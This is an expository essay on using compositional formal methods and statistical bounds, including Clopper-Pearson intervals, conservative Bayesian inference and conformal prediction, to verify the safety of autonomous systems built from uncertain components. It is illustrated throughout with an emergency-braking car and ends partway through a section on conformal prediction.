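# Designing Autonomous Systems from Uncertain Components: Compositional Formal Methods and Their Gaps

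## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars and delivery drones sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without waiting for a person. Engineers build them from parts: sensors, software that interprets the sensor data, a controller, and motors or brakes. They can measure how often and how badly many of these parts err, but a regulator wants to know how often the whole system does something dangerous. Compositional verification is the attempt to derive that figure from separately established facts about the parts, using mathematically proven rules.

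The running example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera and an image-recognition network estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. A controller orders full braking when the estimate falls below a danger threshold, and the brakes slow the car. Someone, usually the manufacturer, must show that the car hits the vehicle ahead in at most a stated fraction of encounters. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software tool for building such arguments, uses almost the same car. It describes a hypothetical regulator who requires the car to stay at least x metres behind the one in front in at least y% of cases, with z confidence.

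The real American rule is a pass-or-fail test, with no y and no z. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in May 2024 requires a car to completely avoid a test vehicle in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. The rule with the three blanks is a research idealisation, but it requires the kind of number that a pass-or-fail test leaves out.

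The main reason to test a car's components, and not only the whole car, is that the car keeps changing. Retraining the camera's network is a small change, but Vin and colleagues point out that it invalidates all earlier tests of the system as a unit. If the argument is made component by component, only the changed component needs new evidence. In *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pinto (2023) argues for composition because the parts come from different suppliers and new capabilities arrive piecemeal. Pinto adds that formal verification algorithms typically scale badly with system size, so a car too complex to analyse as a whole may still be possible to analyse in parts.

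### Error estimates and proofs

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a measurement, model or component may be. For the camera, the output might be an error bar (40 metres, give or take 2), a full probability distribution over distances, or a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so the network should be right on about 90% of the images it scores at 90%. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a white paper that also uses emergency braking as its example, suggests that the car's software should estimate the uncertainty in the position and motion of every relevant object, and in whether the object is there at all or is a "ghost". One common method is to train several networks from different starting points and use the spread of their answers as a measure of uncertainty.

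The word "uncertainty" covers two different things. Thermal noise in the image sensor makes the distance estimate jitter from one frame to the next, and no amount of extra data removes the jitter. This random variation is called aleatoric uncertainty. If the training images include hardly any overturned lorries, the network's error on overturned lorries is unknown. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. Engineers have long experience with noise and with equipment that fails in familiar ways, but Pinto argues that lack of knowledge seems to predominate in autonomous systems. This matters for anyone who wants a bound, because a distribution fitted to ordinary traffic can describe the jitter very well and still not account for overturned lorries.

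Probability and confidence are also easy to confuse. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 randomly chosen encounters and the car never hits anything. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.3%, or, from the same runs, with 99.9% confidence that it is at most 0.7%. The 0.3% is a limit on how often the car collides, while the 95% describes how reliable the engineers' procedure is. If many teams repeated the procedure, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. Any team that got a false one could not tell from its own data.

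Vin and colleagues turn this into a definition. A verification procedure takes a requested confidence c and returns a number p, a lower bound on the probability that the system behaves as required. The procedure is sound if

P(p ≤ true probability of correct behaviour) ≥ c.

The outer P ranges over repetitions of the procedure, while the probability inside the brackets ranges over drives of the car. The example assumes, at 99.9% confidence, that full braking produces a given slowdown with probability at least 99%. These two numbers are not interchangeable. A neural network's "confidence score" for a single image is different from both, and it guarantees nothing until someone has checked it against outcomes.

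Formal verification aims to prove that a model M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), usually with an explicit description E of the environment. For the braking car, M could be the controller's program together with equations for the car's motion, P could be "the gap never falls below 5 metres", and E would list what the vehicle ahead may do. A proof covers every case that M and E allow, rather than only the cases someone tested, but it requires someone to write down M and E first.

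The camera's error estimate usually can't serve as a premise in such a proof, because an ordinary proof needs a premise that holds in every case it covers, and "within 2 metres in 99% of images" does not. The analyst can use a method that calculates with probabilities instead, but then the 99% has to be right, and a measured rate is a random quantity that varies from one batch of images to another. If the measured rate is too favourable, the verification tool can pass an unsafe car. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise earlier work for putting measured rates straight into the model.

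An average detection rate can also hide how much the rate varies with distance. In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues use an artificial detector whose chance of detecting an obstacle falls smoothly with distance. By their formula, the chance is about 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Pooling data spread evenly between those distances gives a rate of roughly 50%, which is accurate for the whole range but about 12 percentage points too high for a car 40 metres from an obstacle.

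*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a verification tool can be unable to finish even when the error bound is reasonably tight by statistical standards, because the tool must track every position the car might be in while new uncertainty enters at each step. An earlier paper, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), explains that purely formal methods need a realistic model of the environment before their results mean much in practice, while purely statistical methods cannot use what engineers already know about how a car moves.

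### One encounter, step by step

A small calculation shows how far an error rate per image is from a collision rate per encounter. Cleaveland and colleagues start one of their experiments with the car 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second, and require a gap of more than 5 metres throughout. At each step the gap shrinks by speed times the length of the step, and the speed drops by the braking rate times the length of the step. Let the controller decide twice a second, and let full braking remove 8 metres per second every second. If every camera reading is good, the gap and speed run as follows:

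| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 0 |

A trace is a record like this one, giving the state of the car and its surroundings at each step of one run. Safety properties are statements about traces. For example, "the gap always stays above 5 metres" is true of this trace.

Suppose a bad camera reading overstates the distance so much that the controller leaves the brakes off for that half-second. One bad reading at the start adds 10 metres to the stopping distance, and the car stops with 10 metres to spare. Two at the start add 20 metres, which closes the gap completely and breaks the rule. Two at the end, when the car has slowed to 4 metres per second, add only 4 metres, and the car stops 16 metres short. Whether the car breaks the rule therefore depends on when the errors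 occur as well as how many there are.

Suppose the camera gives a bad reading 1% of the time. If errors are independent, the first two readings are both bad in 1 encounter in 10,000. If errors come from low sun, which is still there half a second later, both readings can be bad in as many as 1 encounter in 100. The error rate is 1% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to calculate how often both readings are bad.

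The car also operates in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what its sensors see next. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes emergency braking as a loop in which the sensor, the controller and the vehicle are connected through the environment. If a bad reading delays braking, the car is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it would have been, so the camera's next image is one that an error-free run would not have produced. Engineers can measure the camera's error rate on a fixed set of images, but its error rate on the road may differ, because how often the car meets each kind of image depends on how it drives, and so partly on the camera's earlier mistakes.

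### Terms for joining the parts

A contract pairs what a component assumes about its surroundings with what it guarantees in return. In an example from Vin and colleagues, the maker of a laser distance sensor guarantees a maximum error provided there is no rain or snow. In a snowstorm the guarantee does not apply, so a wildly wrong reading does not breach the contract. The reading may still cause a crash, so the car's manufacturer has to deal with that case separately.

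An abstraction is a simpler model that replaces a component. No verification tool can work through every image a camera might record, so an analyst might replace the camera with the rule "returns some number within 2 metres of the true distance". Anything the analyst proves about a car with this simplified camera also holds for the real car, as long as the real camera obeys the rule. An abstraction is conservative if it includes every behaviour of the real component. It may also include behaviours that never occur, which makes proofs harder to obtain but does not make them wrong.

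The union bound is the rule that the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the camera fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 and the brakes in at most 1 in 2,000, then at least one of them fails in at most 1.5 encounters in 1,000. The bound holds however the failures depend on one another. The rule also applies to confidence. Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distances into bins, compute a separate interval for each bin, and use the union bound to limit the chance that any interval is wrong. With 50 bins and a target of 99% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.98% confidence.

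Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered their data and those in which the system operates. A bound on a camera's error estimated from dry summer roads may not hold in January. Rueß and Burton note that an engineer learns less about real-world traffic from five hours of driving on a highway in Alaska than from driving at the Gate of India. Besides shift, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point to the rigid assumptions behind many existing guarantees for camera-based systems, such as a fixed limit on the error or a single known distribution.

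### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the bound on the part is true depends on the data and how it was collected. The images must resemble those the car will meet, be labelled correctly, and be numerous enough. Even a faultless procedure leaves the chance of error that its confidence level allows. The statistics may also rest on assumptions. For example, Cleaveland and colleagues widen their intervals to allow for change within each bin, and their theorem assumes that the intervals are wide enough. They report that this largely held in their case studies and leave the theory for later.

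A combining rule is sound if, given true bounds on the parts, it always produces a true bound on the whole. Whether a rule is sound is a mathematical question. The union bound is sound. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 to conclude that camera and radar fail together once in a million encounters is unsound unless something guarantees that the failures are independent, and heavy snow can blind both. Vin and colleagues prove their rules sound on the assumption that each piece of evidence was obtained independently of the others. This assumption is about how the engineers work and does not require the parts to fail independently.

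No proof about a model can establish that the model matches the world. Vin and colleagues note that their test-based guarantees are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and road to future work. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling among its main challenges. In the older successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, the boundary between a system and its environment was well defined, but it is much less well defined for a car in rush-hour traffic. The usual remedy is a model that includes more behaviour than can really occur. However, if the model allows the vehicle ahead to stop instantly from any speed, a car following at a normal distance cannot be proved safe. The analyst therefore has to rule some behaviour out, and each exclusion is a claim about real traffic that needs its own evidence.

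## Setting a safety threshold and dividing it among components

A safety threshold needs a number, a unit and a list of the events that count towards it. The best-known one comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition, which normally destroys the aircraft, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. This figure appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Milder outcomes have looser limits of about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins.

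The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from assumptions and estimates, not direct measurement. In the 1960s the British officials who certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit is therefore already a share of an error budget, and it depends on the guess of 100. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit on each one and still exceed the total threefold.

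The number also has a limited scope. With a few narrow exceptions, the FAA allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. For mistakes in requirements, design and code, it relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. The FAA also says the figures are not accident-rate goals.

Car makers work with ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine the event's grade, the strictest being ASIL D. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the hardware targets as at most 10 failures per billion hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) for ASIL D and at most 100 for ASIL B and C. According to In Compliance Magazine, this metric covers random hardware failures, while systematic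 failures are addressed through the development process. In the braking car, the camera's chip therefore has a numerical target that the network misjudging the distance lacks. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to two companion standards for risks that do not come from a fault, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and describe both as frameworks for building a safety argument.

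Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard with no numerical threshold. In June 2026 the government published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation, now closed, on ten draft principles. These describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. Clinch and Chamberlayne, writing about their law firm's response, object that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users is a weaker standard than the one intended.

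Some people suggested a numerical target, such as x% fewer collisions than human drivers. The government decided against it because British trials will for some time be too small to give statistically significant results, because collision records are unreliable in some areas, and because collision statistics arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It expects instead that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible, but *Automated vehicles* contains no calculation showing that this behaviour would produce that level of safety. It also gives the maker of the braking car no figure to divide among camera, controller and brakes, so the maker has to set one.

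### Hours, encounters and decisions

Suppose the manufacturer allows one collision per 100,000 hours of driving, and the car needs emergency braking once every 100 hours. (Both figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The conversion is

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × probability of collision per encounter,

so 10⁻⁵ per hour becomes 10⁻³ per encounter. This depends on how the car drives. A car that follows too closely might need emergency braking every 10 hours. It could still meet the limit of 10⁻³ per encounter while colliding ten times as often per hour as the manufacturer intended.

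The encounter worked through earlier contains five braking decisions. If the manufacturer treats any bad decision as a collision, the union bound allows each decision an error probability of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴. This limit is conservative, since the car in that example could have one bad reading without colliding.

This limit is not comparable to an error rate measured over ordinary driving, because it applies only to decisions made during encounters, while the measured rate is an average over mostly empty road. At two decisions a second, the car makes 720,000 decisions in 100 hours, and only five of them fall within the encounter. A camera that is wrong on exactly those five has an error rate of 7 in a million, nearly 30 times lower than the limit, yet the car crashes in every encounter. Salako and Muhammad, who work with failures per classification, acknowledge that their examples include no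 calibrated conversion to risk per mile or per hour.

Aviation has a similar problem because the FAA divides the average probability of failure per flight by the average flight time. In an example from MathPages, two systems both score 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on 10-hour flights, but only one has a risk that grows with the length of the flight. On 2-hour flights, that system still scores 10⁻⁹. The other, whose risk per flight is fixed, scores 5 × 10⁻⁹ and misses the target, although the system itself hasn't changed.

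A threshold can also cover a whole period. *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)* gives the example of keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours below 0.05. At a constant rate, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But a part that wears out could meet the same limit with nearly all of its risk in the last few hundred hours.

### How many tests a threshold needs

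If the car collides with probability p in each encounter and encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the collision probability is at most p, engineers need enough clean tests to make that chance no more than 1 − c. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/p. For p = 10⁻³, the exact value of n is 2,995. The tests must be a random sample of the encounters the car will meet in use, and the car must stay the same throughout.

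The formula assumes that no encounter ends in a collision, so a car that only just meets its threshold will almost certainly fail the test. Even a car with half the permitted collision probability has only a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 encounters without a collision. To have a 95% chance, it needs a true collision probability of about 1 in 58,000. Engineers can plan to allow one collision, but then they need about 4,740 encounters.

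For aviation's threshold of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule of 3/p requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because they would require far too much testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

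In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars and found that demonstrating their reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a fatality. In a company statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

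Mileage has since grown a great deal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers 7.14 million miles that Waymo vehicles had driven without a human driver by October 2023, and *Automated vehicles* gives 56.7 million by January 2025. That is about a fifth of 275 million. Even if none of those miles had involved a fatality, they would support a limit of only about 5.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. The count is almost two years old, so the current total is presumably much higher.

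Measuring the rate of more common events takes far fewer miles. Waymo's peer-reviewed research on the same 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is still true for fatalities, but there is now enough driving to compare injury rates, at least for one company in the places where it operates. However, the miles come from cars already carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the decision to put those cars into service.

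### Starting from earlier evidence

The calculation behind the 275 million miles uses no evidence about the car except its mileage. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also use earlier evidence, through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a full probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, and updates it with test results. Engineers rarely know enough to justify a full distribution, so Zhao and colleagues require only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε", and a tiny failure rate that no real car could beat. Of all the priors consistent with these two constraints, they use the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

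Call the engineers' initial confidence θ. When the tests produce no failures, the worst prior puts θ at exactly ε and the remaining doubt just above the limit p, where an unacceptable car is most likely to produce a clean record. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this formula to the human fatality rate, with ε set a hundred times lower. Engineers who start out 90% sure of having reached ε need 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million, while those who start out 10% sure need 476 million. For the braking car, with p = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the same formula gives 755 tests at θ = 0.9, 2,973 at θ = 0.5 and about 5,190 at θ = 0.1.

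The obvious objection is that the result depends heavily on θ. At θ = 0.95 the formula requires no tests, because the engineers already have the 95% confidence they set out to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, the record of similar systems and verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. In a mailing-list message from December 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers argues that this is more realistic than counting miles alone, since nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. That seems right, but it leaves open whether 90% is the correct figure. The method also cannot support a claim better than ε, however much failure-free driving the car completes.

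Salako and Muhammad found a less obvious problem. They consider a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and that fails once after a long clean record. If the log records only that a failure happened, enough further operation without failure restores the assessor's 95% confidence. If the log also records which kind of failure it was, and the assessor knows only that the total failure rate cannot be zero, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor almost never makes that particular mistake, in which case a single occurrence is strong evidence against the monitor.

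Recovery becomes possible again if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, but it is slow. After about 9 × 10¹¹ clean classifications and one failure, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more clean classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as with the less detailed log. The less detailed log therefore gave a more optimistic answer, even though the method assumes the worst case at every step.

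When Salako and Muhammad allow some doubt about whether classifications are independent, the worst-case confidence at first rises with the number of clean results. It then falls and eventually approaches zero, because a very long clean run may just mean that conditions stayed easy.

The 95% here also differs in meaning from the 95% in the soundness definition introduced earlier. Here it is how strongly an assessor should believe the bound, given the prior evidence. The soundness definition requires a procedure that gives a true bound at least 95% of the time. Someone combining component bounds cannot treat the two as interchangeable.

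### Splitting the budget

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show a collision probability of at most 10⁻³ per encounter by testing ten components separately. Assume that the car collides only if at least one component breaks its specification. With equal shares, each component may fail with probability 10⁻⁴. The doubt has to be shared as well. For all ten bounds to hold with 95% confidence, the union bound allows each a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so each needs 99.5% confidence. Then

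n ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.9999), which gives 52,981 tests per component.

The 52,981 tests for each component are almost 18 times the 2,995 for the whole car. A factor of ten comes from the smaller failure probability and the rest from the higher confidence. If every component needs its own tests, the total is 529,810. For all ten components to have a 95% chance of passing without a failure, each would need a true failure probability of about 1 in 10 million. The engineers could test all ten in the same 52,981 drives, but if they can run the whole car that often, 2,995 drives without a failure would have been enough to show directly that it meets the safety threshold.

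So decomposition on its own makes testing more expensive. The savings have to come from somewhere else, and proof is the most direct source. If engineers prove that the controller always brakes when the distance estimate is below the threshold, the controller needs no statistical share of the budget, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. Suppose that proofs have dealt with everything except the camera and the brakes. The manufacturer can then give the larger share to whichever is harder to test:

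| What is tested | Allowed failure probability | Confidence | Failure-free tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole car | 10⁻³ | 95% | 2,995 |
| Each of ten components | 10⁻⁴ | 99.5% | 52,981 |
| Camera and brakes, equal shares | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 97.5% | 7,376 each |
| Camera, larger share | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% | 3,445 |
| Brakes, smaller share | 10⁻⁴ | 99.5% | 52,981 |

The camera needs fewer than half as many tests with unequal shares as with equal ones. The brakes need many more, but a test rig can apply them day and night. The camera still needs more tests than the whole car would, so testing the components separately saves money only if a camera test costs less than a drive, for instance because it uses recorded images.

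Reusing evidence can also help. The brakes need no new tests after the network is retrained, unless the new network changes how the car uses them. Reusing evidence for the component that did change is harder. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven its 69 million clean miles and then receives an update. The new version needs about 19 million more miles if engineers are 99% sure that it is no worse, but about 170 million if they are 80% sure, which is more than the original version needed.

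Redundancy appears to reduce the testing needed the most. If the car had two sensors that failed independently, each could fail in about 1 encounter in 32, and 115 tests of each without a failure would be enough. But this reduction depends entirely on the sensors failing independently, which those tests would not show.

### Fault trees and components that err without failing

Safety engineers usually allocate a budget with a fault tree. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* describes a method that starts from a top event, such as the violation of a safety goal, and works down through AND and OR gates to faults in individual components. For the braking car, the top event is a collision, with a budget of 10⁻³ per encounter. The camera and the brakes meet at an OR gate because a failure of either can cause a collision, so their shares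 must add up to no more than 10⁻³. If the brakes have two circuits and either alone can stop the car, the circuits meet at an AND gate. If the circuits fail independently, each can fail with probability 10⁻² and the pair will still meet a share of 10⁻⁴. The FAA expects separate studies to check that independence.

This works well for a hydraulic line, which either holds pressure or leaks. A leaking line stays broken until someone repairs it, and fleet records show how often lines leak. A learned camera network fits the scheme badly. It may put a vehicle at 43 metres when the true distance is 40, even when every part is working as designed. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the car's speed and on the next few readings. In the encounter worked out earlier, two bad readings at the start caused the car to break the rule, while two at the end did no harm. A fault tree with a single box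 labelled "camera error" can't distinguish these two cases.

The box also needs a probability, but the network has no fixed error rate. In a typical design, it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so its error rate depends on which images it receives on the road. All cars with the same software also share its mistakes, whereas a leak in one car's brake line is usually weak evidence of a leak in another's.

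An engineer could relabel the box "a pattern of distance errors that the controller cannot tolerate". That event would belong in the fault tree, but its probability depends on the controller, the brakes and the traffic as well as the camera, so an engineer could not measure it by testing the camera alone. The FAA recommends Markov analysis, which models a system's transitions between states, when a fault tree cannot easily represent them. For the camera, a Markov model would need error probabilities that vary with distance and conditions, and a justified bound on each.

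## Bounding the error of a single component

The simplest bound on a component comes from pass/fail tests. Engineers decide what counts as a failure, such as a distance estimate more than 2 metres too high, then run n tests and count k failures. The formula used earlier works only when k is zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which bears the names of the two statisticians who devised it, extends it to any k. Its one-sided version takes as the upper bound the failure probability p that solves

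P(at most k failures in n tests, if each fails with probability p) = 1 − c,

where c is the confidence.

Suppose the camera fails 3 tests out of 1,000. The measured failure rate is 0.3%, but the upper bound is higher: with 95% confidence, the camera fails in at most 0.77% of cases like those tested. This statement fits the soundness definition given earlier, so it can go directly into a proof that calculates with probabilities.

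A common shortcut treats the measured rate as normally distributed and adds 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.58%. It works badly for rare failures. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000, about 37% of teams that run 1,000 tests will see no failures, and the shortcut will give them a bound of zero. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) notes that the shortcut's actual confidence can be far below the stated level even for very large samples. The Wilson interval, a popular alternative, can also fall short of the stated level when the rate is close to 0 or 1. For that reason, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals even though they are wider, as do Cleaveland and colleagues and Peper and colleagues.

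The Clopper-Pearson method assumes that the tests are independent and have the same failure probability. Images drawn at random from traffic satisfy this even though some are harder than others, because every draw has the same chance of being a hard one. A fixed plan with one test at each of 1,000 chosen distances does not, because the failure probability varies with distance. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) shows that one-sided bounds on the average failure probability can then have less than their stated confidence, and lists several published papers that wrongly claimed otherwise. The two-sided interval remains valid at any confidence level of 50% or more. A bound calculated from tests with no failures also remains valid, because a run without failures is less likely when the probabilities are unequal than when they are equal with the same average.

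### A table of mistakes

A single failure rate treats all mistakes alike, although mistaking a near vehicle for a distant one is far worse than the reverse. Engineers can instead sort the true distances and the camera's estimates into near, middle and far, and count how often each true class leads to each estimated class. These counts form a confusion matrix, here with nine entries. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) turns such a matrix into a probabilistic model of the whole system. It points out that the measured entries can be off by an arbitrary amount and experiments with a tool that converts the counts into a confidence interval for the system's safety.

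*Interval POMDP Shielding* puts a Clopper-Pearson interval on each entry in the table. Suppose the camera classifies 5 of 1,000 images of near vehicles as far. By the union bound, giving each of the nine intervals 99.44% confidence ensures 95% confidence that all nine are right. The measured rate for this entry is 0.5%, and its interval runs from about 0.09% to 1.5%. Each row must also add up to 1, which rules out some combinations. The remaining tables form a set that contains the true one with 95% confidence, and a proof has to work for every table in the set.

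This is more useful in a proof than one overall rate, because each row describes what happens in a particular state of the world. But every row needs its own images, and images of nearby vehicles in emergencies are the hardest to collect.

### Split conformal prediction

Clopper-Pearson starts with a fixed size of error and bounds how often the camera exceeds it. Conformal prediction works the other way round: engineers choose how often they can accept a miss, and the method finds how large the error bound must be. The split version, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe as the most widely used, has four steps:

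1. Train the network, freeze it, and collect N fresh images with known distances. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each image a score that grows with the network's mistake. The simplest is the size of the error, |estimate − true distance|.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the acceptable miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
4. For each new image, report the estimate plus or minus q.

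With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error. If q is 1.8 metres and the camera estimates 40 metres, the interval runs from 38.2 to 41.8 metres.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is within q exactly when it takes one of the first 95 places, which happens with probability 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable, but 99 consecutive frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from tomorrow's drive, because they resemble one another more than they resemble that frame.

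A poorly chosen score still gives a valid interval, but a wide one. For the braking car, engineers might use the signed error (estimate minus true distance) as the score, because only overestimates delay braking. The controller could then subtract q from every reading.

The method also needs at least 19 calibration images at α = 0.05, because with fewer the required rank is higher than N and the interval becomes infinite. Meeting the earlier limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per braking decision would take at least 4,999 images, and with exactly that many, q would be the largest error among them.

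### An average over calibration sets

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. They draw only one. Coverage is the share of new cases in which the interval contains the true distance, and for one fixed calibration set it is some definite number that the engineers do not know. If the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, this number follows a known distribution across calibration sets:

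coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(N + 1)α⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example this is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and 2.5% of them give coverage below 90%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) puts it in more technical terms, the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution.

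So "this camera's error is within 1.8 metres at least 95% of the time" would be a false premise for 44% of teams. The engineers can fix this by using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th, which makes coverage at least 95% for about 96% of calibration sets. They then have a bound and a separate confidence, as the soundness definition requires. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same Beta distribution to choose the size of the calibration set when computing which states a system can reach.

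*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a quicker but cruder formula, which raises the target coverage by γ, where e^(−2Nγ²) is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. With N = 1,000 calibration errors and 95% confidence, this formula uses about the 990th smallest error, while the exact Beta calculation needs only the 962nd and the standard method would use the 951st.

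### An average over inputs

Raising the rank does not remove the second average, which is over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

The same thing can happen to the braking car. Suppose 4% of images have low sun. The camera's interval contains the true distance in 98% of ordinary images but only 25% of low-sun ones. Overall coverage is 0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 25%, or just over 95%, so the bound is correct as stated, even though the interval misses the true distance in three out of four low-sun images.

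Suppose that each miss keeps the brakes off for half a second, so that two misses at the start of an encounter close the gap, as in the earlier example. An analyst who assumes a 5% miss rate in every state and independent successive misses calculates the probability of two misses as 0.05², or 1 in 400. In low sun the probability is 0.75², or 56%. If 4% of encounters happen in low sun, the overall probability is about 2.3%, nine times the analyst's figure. This calculation still assumes that misses are independent within each kind of light, and the true figure is higher if they cluster.

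*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports this pattern in real medical images, where rare and dangerous classes such as melanoma can get too little coverage while common moles get too much. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calibrates safe and unsafe scenes separately, because an average over both does not account for the imbalance in the data.

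### Why no method covers every input

A guarantee of 95% coverage for each possible image would be better. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, at least when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact image recurs.

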